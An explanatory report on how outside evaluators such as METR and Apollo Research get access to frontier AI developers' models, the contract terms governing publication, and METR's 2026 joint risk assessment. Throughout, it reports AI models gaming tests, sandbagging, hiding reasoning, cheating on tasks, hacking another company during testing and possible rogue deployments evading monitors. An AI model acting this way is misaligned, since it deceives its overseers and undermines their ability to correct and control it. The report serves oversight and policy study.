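# Voluntary and mandated access for independent evaluators of frontier AI developers

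## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and on what terms

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish results, usually in a "system card" that accompanies each release. An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Independent evaluators are needed for much the same reasons as outside auditors of company accounts. The developer earns money from a release that its own tests might delay, and colleagues who have worked on one system for months tend to share blind spots.

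AI evaluators have mostly had to ask developers for access, without the legal backing that auditors of large companies' accounts have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers and evaluators almost always worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that the public could rarely read the terms on access and publication. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for the evaluators it describes, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in wider access.

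### The evaluators

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues guess that it has a few hundred full-time staff. One of the best-known groups is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Donations pay for most of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, but the companies do supply it with large amounts of free model usage. Apollo Research specialises in studying deception by AI models, where a model covertly pursues a goal while misleading its developer or user.

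Governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including those two countries and the European Union, and works on common methods of measurement. Commercial auditors also examine AI developers, mostly to certify ordinary information security, which is a well-established field. Far fewer outsiders check protections specific to AI, such as those meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

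### What they evaluate

Outside evaluators can assess a single model, the developer's own account of the risk, or the company as a whole.

Testing a model is the oldest and most common kind of outside evaluation. The evaluator gives the model tasks, often in the days or weeks before release, and measures what it can do or how it tends to behave. METR labels each of its model reports according to how the developer was involved. It labels its 2026 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership", and those on the Chinese DeepSeek models "No company involvement".

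An evaluator who reviews a risk report checks the reasoning and evidence behind the developer's own argument that its models are safe enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, assessed a section about AI systems that speed up the research behind their own successors. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

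An assessment of the whole company covers all the models in use, the computing hardware behind them, and the people and rules that govern both. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider view because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. An auditor might show that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but never look at an internal research model with broader permissions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already announced a plan for a wider assessment, covering near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry.

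Developers have described the outside evaluator's role more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, wrote in 2025 that third parties can confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". In this view, outsiders assist the developer's own process, whereas an assessor of the whole company would also have to judge whether that process is adequate.

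### Why loss of control needs evidence from inside

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades scenarios by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Testing the released product makes sense for many kinds of misuse. For example, an evaluator can pose as a customer seeking help with a cyberattack. But loss of control can start before release, because developers use new models inside the company before they sell them, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out. An agent at work there might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and a test timed to the public release would come too late to catch it. METR still thought such tests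 were probably necessary, but not sufficient. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) observed that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during the testing itself.

A second difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the chain of thought of the model o3, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested therefore made the model behave better, and a good score on an ordinary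 test may partly reflect that awareness. The result is for one model and the effect was partial, since o3 acted covertly under every condition. Apollo Research still tells evaluators to assume that awareness of testing always distorts results obtained from outputs alone. That seems a reasonable working rule, though Apollo Research would itself gain from the deeper access it recommends.

Some evidence, including some training records, cannot be obtained by testing a finished model. Developers read chains of thought to catch bad intentions, which works only while the model has no incentive to hide them. If training rewards or penalises the chain of thought, the model may learn to omit incriminating reasoning and act on it anyway. OpenAI accidentally trained models this way and published an investigation. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading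 CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models, but leaves a chance of perhaps 3% that the error taught them to suppress mention of goals such as seeking power. Anthropic made similar errors more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying the facts of one of them. An outsider with access only to the finished models could hardly have reconstructed any of this.

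Records of incidents matter for a similar reason. One commentary, *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, argues that people know of OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked another company. This claim is hard to prove, but an agent that misbehaved entirely on its developer's computers would leave no outside victim to report it. Finally, a developer may say that it monitors its agents and would notice sabotage. An outsider can best check this by trying to get something past the monitors.

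Even an evaluator with full access could not simply certify a company as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss of control is nascent and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, an evaluator's verdict is much less valuable than the evidence behind it, which other people can debate if they can read it.

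### Levels of access

Evaluators describe their access on a scale from black-box to white-box. Each further kind of access can reveal something that the one before cannot.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to discover that a model can complete a hacking task, or that a certain phrasing gets around its refusals, but the evaluator learns little about why a model failed.

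Raw chains of thought help evaluators understand why a model got a particular result. A model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks the skills or because it held back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The score is the same in both cases, but the reasoning text may show which happened. Developers often hide the raw text from the public and show a summary or nothing.

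Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data, can reveal abilities that don't appear in its ordinary responses. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still have the knowledge to answer, and a little extra training can remove the refusals. Developers can provide part of the same benefit more easily by giving evaluators access to a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse.

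White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's weights and its activations, the internal signals that pass through it as it works. Anthropic used such access on its model Mythos Preview. Apollo Research reports that awareness of being tested appeared in the model's reasoning text at a rate of 0.8%, while probes of its activations found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Someone reading only the reasoning text would have missed most of this awareness.

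Evaluators can learn things from internal documents and staff that they could not learn by inspecting the model, such as that a training run went wrong or that engineers gave an agent permissions the public product never had. After the Hugging Face attack, METR listed what investigators of such incidents would need. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff, and METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

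Researchers define these access levels differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count raw chains of thought as black-box access and fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box". Brundage and colleagues count chains of thought as grey-box and put custom fine-tuning, documents and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Both groups also propose their own graded schemes. Until one prevails, it is safer to ask which materials an evaluator had than which label the access was given.

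Too little time limits an evaluation, just as restricted access does. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

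Developers have real reasons to limit access. Some grey-box outputs let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or bringing evaluators on site, as other industries do with auditors.

### Independence, scope and publication freedom

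Access is only one of the terms on which an evaluator works. Three questions bring out the rest:

- Who controlled the evaluator? Independence is freedom from the company in selection, pay, method and conclusions.
- What could the evaluator see? Scope covers the models, data, records, staff and time that it could use.
- Who decided what the public could read? Publication freedom is the ability to make findings and evidence public without the company's consent.

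An evaluator may depend on a developer for money and for access. It can refuse the money, as METR does, but dependence on access is harder to escape. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this leads evaluators to soften their conclusions without being asked. It also matters a great deal whether the contract gives the company a veto or a redaction right. A veto lets the company block a report's publication, while a redaction right lets it remove only particular non-public information.

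The same evaluator can work under different terms with different developers. METR needed nobody's permission to publish on DeepSeek's models, but it could not see inside the company. When it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, and in exchange Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Google DeepMind gives readers less information. Its reports often mention outside assessors without naming them, and the public cannot tell how much those assessors saw or whether they are free to talk about it.

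Publication matters because most of the people who would act on a finding work for neither the developer nor the evaluator. METR's president, Chris Painter, told U.S. senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter could share METR's non-public evidence with them only as far as its agreements with developers allowed.

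### Between voluntary and mandated access

Evaluators can get access through an agreement that the company may refuse, narrow or end (negotiated, or voluntary, access) or through a law that an authority or court can enforce (statutory, or mandated, access). Most arrangements fall somewhere between the two.

Public promises already make it more awkward for developers to refuse outside evaluation. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in 2024, include such evaluation, though a company that breaks them mainly risks its reputation. The European Code of Practice, also voluntary, goes further because signing makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Governments can also press developers without passing a law, for instance by refusing to buy AI systems that no outsider has examined.

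The AI Act mandates some access by giving the European Commission itself powers to evaluate models. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules that would extend this access to model weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Outside researchers have a longer history with online platforms. Platforms once shared data with them at their own discretion, much as AI developers now grant access, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 made part of that access a right.

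A legal duty does not guarantee a useful evaluation. Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

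## Testing before release under private agreements

### The first tests and the gap after them

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2023 the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, partly to see whether the models could replicate, meaning keep copies of themselves running without human help. The versions of GPT-4 it tested were bad at this. But the team could not fine-tune them, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

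*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audits some people took them for. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR also thought it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, but had none.

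Without such commitments, the companies could stop giving access. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, reported in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving no outside evaluators access before release. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, but only with the safety training in place and without letting the groups fine-tune them. METR's list of reports has a gap from March 2023 to August 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o almost three months after the model's launch.

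The companies did invite outside "red-teamers", experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour. AI Lab Watch thought this a poor substitute for access by evaluators, because a red-teamer improvises for about ten hours, while an evaluator brings standard tests that took perhaps 10,000 hours to develop. Anthropic had said that working with METR required a lot of scientific and engineering support, which may help explain the gap in evaluators' access. But AI Lab Watch could not see why ordinary access through a programming interface should be hard to provide.

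### Days or weeks with a new model

OpenAI gave METR access to o1-preview shortly before the model's launch in September 2024, and testing before release became fairly regular after that. The testing times below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR's reports and omits tests of undisclosed length. An AI model did the research for it, and a person spot-checked and corrected the results.

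| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
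| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days |

Even the three weeks for GPT-5 fall short of the 20 business days in the European Code of Practice.

METR acknowledged that short access limited its results. It found o1-preview no more capable than the best public models it had tested, but "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had tested o3 only briefly and with simple scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. A hurried test shows only the least that a model can do, which is a serious limitation for judging loss of control, where the evaluator usually wants to show that a model *cannot* do something.

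Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. It had received one version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5 and reported Apollo's decision in the system card.

Evaluators gained more access over time. METR and Apollo have been able to read the chains of thought of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). This gave Apollo evidence beyond test scores when it evaluated GPT-5.5. Apollo set up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to remove the ability in question. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of these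 samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% of comparison samples.

METR used an AI system to read through GPT-5's reasoning. This review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model that METR could not easily test itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public did not get the full checklist. Sato, a METR staff member, explained that METR had redacted some of its details and wording, along with longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions, but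 readers cannot check that claim.

Evaluators with better access may still be unable to get a usable measurement. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chains of thought and to a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. It added that evaluators cannot establish through ordinary testing before release whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because detecting this requires deep access to internal systems.

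### What OpenAI's contracts allow

Some of the terms behind these tests are public because OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

The publication clause lets a tester use its results for non-commercial research and academic publication if it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. The tester must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. Since approval is a separate condition, it seems to apply even to a text that contains no confidential information. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply and does not limit the grounds for refusal, so its wording gives OpenAI a veto over publication.

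The same clause defines confidential information to include non-public models, their outputs, and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. A model, including an individual version or snapshot, is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. Evaluators often test an earlier version than the one released, as METR did with GPT-4.5, and if the clause is read literally, their results on that version could remain confidential after the launch. The same reading would keep findings about a model confidential for as long as OpenAI uses it only internally, and those may be the most important findings about loss of control.

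A broader confidentiality clause covers the terms of the agreement, the tester's own work product, and whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research. A tester bound by it would need OpenAI's consent to publish the agreement. The clause makes exceptions for information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that the tester lawfully got from someone else. It also forbids the tester to use confidential information for anything except its services to OpenAI, so an evaluator could not use such information in a wider study of the industry unless OpenAI agreed.

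The last excerpt is less restrictive. It uses different legal terms, perhaps because it comes from another kind of agreement. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers can publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version of a model without approval, but need written approval to publish results from any other version. They may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts contains an exception for a tester who decides on its own to warn a regulator or the public about a danger.

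OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results.

In practice OpenAI seems to have used these rights sparingly. It says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 among those published after such a review. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR had an informal understanding that this approval did not extend to its conclusions about risk, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR was also free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. Still, it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal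 oversight. An informal understanding protects an evaluator only while the company honours it, and the company would be most tempted to abandon it over a seriously damaging finding.

These terms fit the Frontier Model Forum's view that outsiders assist the developer's own process. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and giving them only the minimum information necessary. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. This approach is reasonable for helping a developer make better decisions, but it is less suitable if the public is supposed to rely on the result, because the developer controls the timing and depth of a check on itself.

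The Forum's list of assessments includes a "holistic review", in which outsiders examine how a developer reasons from its evidence to the claim that a model is safe. The Forum warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work under stress. METR has carried out several reviews of roughly this type at Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

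In 2025 Anthropic began writing reports on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

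Anthropic completed an assurance checklist too. METR asked it to confirm, for example, that no training had silently reduced a dangerous ability, and that the model had not been penalised for reasoning about deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might not have noticed this without METR's question.

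METR could check few of the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and had interviewed one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic withheld those estimates from the public, although METR considered them material to its assessment. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

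METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden goals. Anthropic relied on the model's inability to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought a model could learn to conceal a bad motive without spelling it out. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. Anthropic checked the review before publication and changed nothing.

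The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), appeared in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the report on February 11, six days after launching the model, so METR's review could not have delayed the release. But METR said that the model's weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident that the risk was very low.

METR saw the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found all five defensible, though it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

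METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, since the model might have recognised them as tests and Anthropic had not analysed this effect in depth. METR's own measurements found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not used identical methods to detect cheating. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Its recommendations included that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its own use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%.

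During the publication check, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. Anthropic had meanwhile revised its own report, so METR wrote a second version of the review that dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. METR published both versions and recommended the earlier one. Publishing both is useful because a developer can correct its report privately before the public sees the criticism, and people who read only the final version would overestimate how well the developer had reasoned unaided.

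METR's third and most critical review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the section adequately supported this claim.

Anthropic had again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, and this time METR could read the questions. In the most important one, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out, which METR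 thought might have influenced their answers.

Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, a fact that readers of the public report had no way to discover. METR wrote in its summary that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one.

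METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate AI research, but progress might speed up dangerously well before that point, for instance if AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported such automation in months of public use.

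### How much the published criticism proves

Anthropic had the right to veto both of the 2026 reviews, but METR published them with the criticism intact and, in the May review, with no redactions. METR also kept its access, and Anthropic gave it non-public evidence again for a later risk report that year. This is evidence against the fear that evaluators under such contracts can publish only praise.

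In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low, so the reviews are weaker evidence about what would happen if the stakes were higher. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have let METR publish the opposite conclusion about a model it was already selling. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. OpenAI's published excerpts include no comparable right for testers.

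The developers also chose whether to invite anyone, and whom. All the model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies that expect to do well, or that care more about safety, are presumably more willing to open their records to a known critic, so the experience at Anthropic may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. A company could also pick a gentler reviewer next time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take part of this choice away from management, because it can request an external review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

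METR has said that it wants to replace general vetoes with rights to redact. Its joint pilot with four developers in early 2026 went further. Each company joined by agreement, but none had the right to approve the industry-wide report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

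## METR's joint assessment of four developers in early 2026

In 2025, METR planned an industry-wide assessment of loss-of-control risk. It intended to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the resulting pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on May 19.

### How the pilot worked

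Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before planned publication, METR sent them a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

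METR had limited freedom to investigate. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with Hjalmar Wijk, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR therefore had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence. It could ask, for example, whether a model's architecture allowed it to think in an internal code instead of English, and all four companies said they did not use such architectures. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed problems nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of doors that might be unlocked.

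Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, until the companies had settled their redactions, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR refers to non-public models by animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation read the model's output. Companies would be unlikely to share trade secrets without such rules, but the rules also delayed wider discussion. Cotra recalls that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more people, long after the questionnaire was finished.

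### Why METR assessed companies instead of releases

The pilot's schedule was not tied to product launches because, as METR had argued earlier, tests timed to a release can miss the dangers of internal use. The pilot covered whatever models the companies were running at the time.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives another reason. Testing a model can show what it can do and how it tends to behave, but its opportunities to do harm depend on the company's security. That security mattered less when agents were too unreliable to exploit gaps in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument.

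Under periodic assessment, a company could start using a stronger model the day after the assessment window closed, and no outsider would examine it until the next round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026. The first report also appeared nine weeks after its window closed, and METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months. Periodic assessments therefore work best alongside tests of important new models, and METR has continued to do both.

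### Means, motive and opportunity

METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

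METR judged the agents' means using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which a rogue deployment would need to grow and survive. In one trial that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

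On motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people or both, according to the advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer would not look suspiciously precise. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. The 44 incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests, so the number depends partly on what companies noticed and chose to share, and does not measure how often agents misbehave.

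The incidents also suggest that the agents' motives were fairly limited. Agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete a hard task, or to appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely reason for a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would be to get extra computing power for an assigned task.

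Agents had some opportunity because they often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' actions. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Part of this evidence came from a METR researcher who had spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, in a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had started.

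METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR said its broad evidence and deep access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

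METR judged what agents could plausibly have done, not what they were caught doing. 80,000 Hours dropped the word "plausibly" when it summarised this finding. The more reassuring half of METR's conclusion assumes that the company investigates and responds, so it is less comforting if the company never notices anything wrong.

### The terms METR disclosed

The companies had no right to approve the joint report, and METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. However, Anthropic could veto a METR review that came out five months later, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

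METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without the public learning of it. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw. METR warns staff in its confidentiality policy that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, so a departure would be hard to detect.

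The companies that stayed in the assessment could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. It removed a number of interesting supporting details without telling readers. Another expert might have thought one of those details important but would not have known it existed.

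For some later work, METR secured a better rule that let it tell readers about redactions and their importance. METR therefore disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These redactions severely limit what readers can check.

Finally, METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Careful authors routinely drop such claims, but METR might have kept equally weak ones that flattered a company. The report could then be too favorable even if every statement in it were true.

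METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The lack of comparisons is probably a greater loss to readers than the omitted claims. A policymaker can learn from the report that four companies share a problem, but will find it harder to tell which of them most needs to fix it. Comparisons might also have given the weakest company a reason to improve.

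METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". It said in its redaction statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions. METR called the pilot an excellent step towards a method that others could repeat, and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. The finding gives this defence some support, because it suggests that METR does not publish only good news. The four companies stayed in a project whose public report said that their own agents could plausibly have started operating without their knowledge.

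Still, readers have to trust METR's judgment about which of the things they cannot see were important. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies, but the pilot only partly allowed this.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* attributes the pilot's limits to voluntary cooperation rather than METR's design, and asks Congress to require what METR had to request. This is persuasive about silent exit, since a company could not leave if the law required it to take part, but less persuasive about unflagged redactions, since METR itself decided which redactions were worth mentioning.

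### How silent exit distorts the results

METR's finding is about four named companies, so it would still be true of them if a fifth had secretly withdrawn. But a secret withdrawal could mislead readers who use the published assessments to judge the whole industry.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 developers join an assessment with METR's exit rule, and that 50 of them (25%) have a serious problem. After reading their private reports, 40 of those 50 withdraw, and all the other developers stay in. The assessor then publishes 160 assessments, of which 10 (6.25%) show a serious problem. A reader who took the published assessments as typical would think serious problems were a quarter as common as they are.

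More generally, if a share *p* of developers has a serious problem, and a share *w* of those developers withdraws while nobody else does, the share of published assessments that show a problem is

*p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *pw*).

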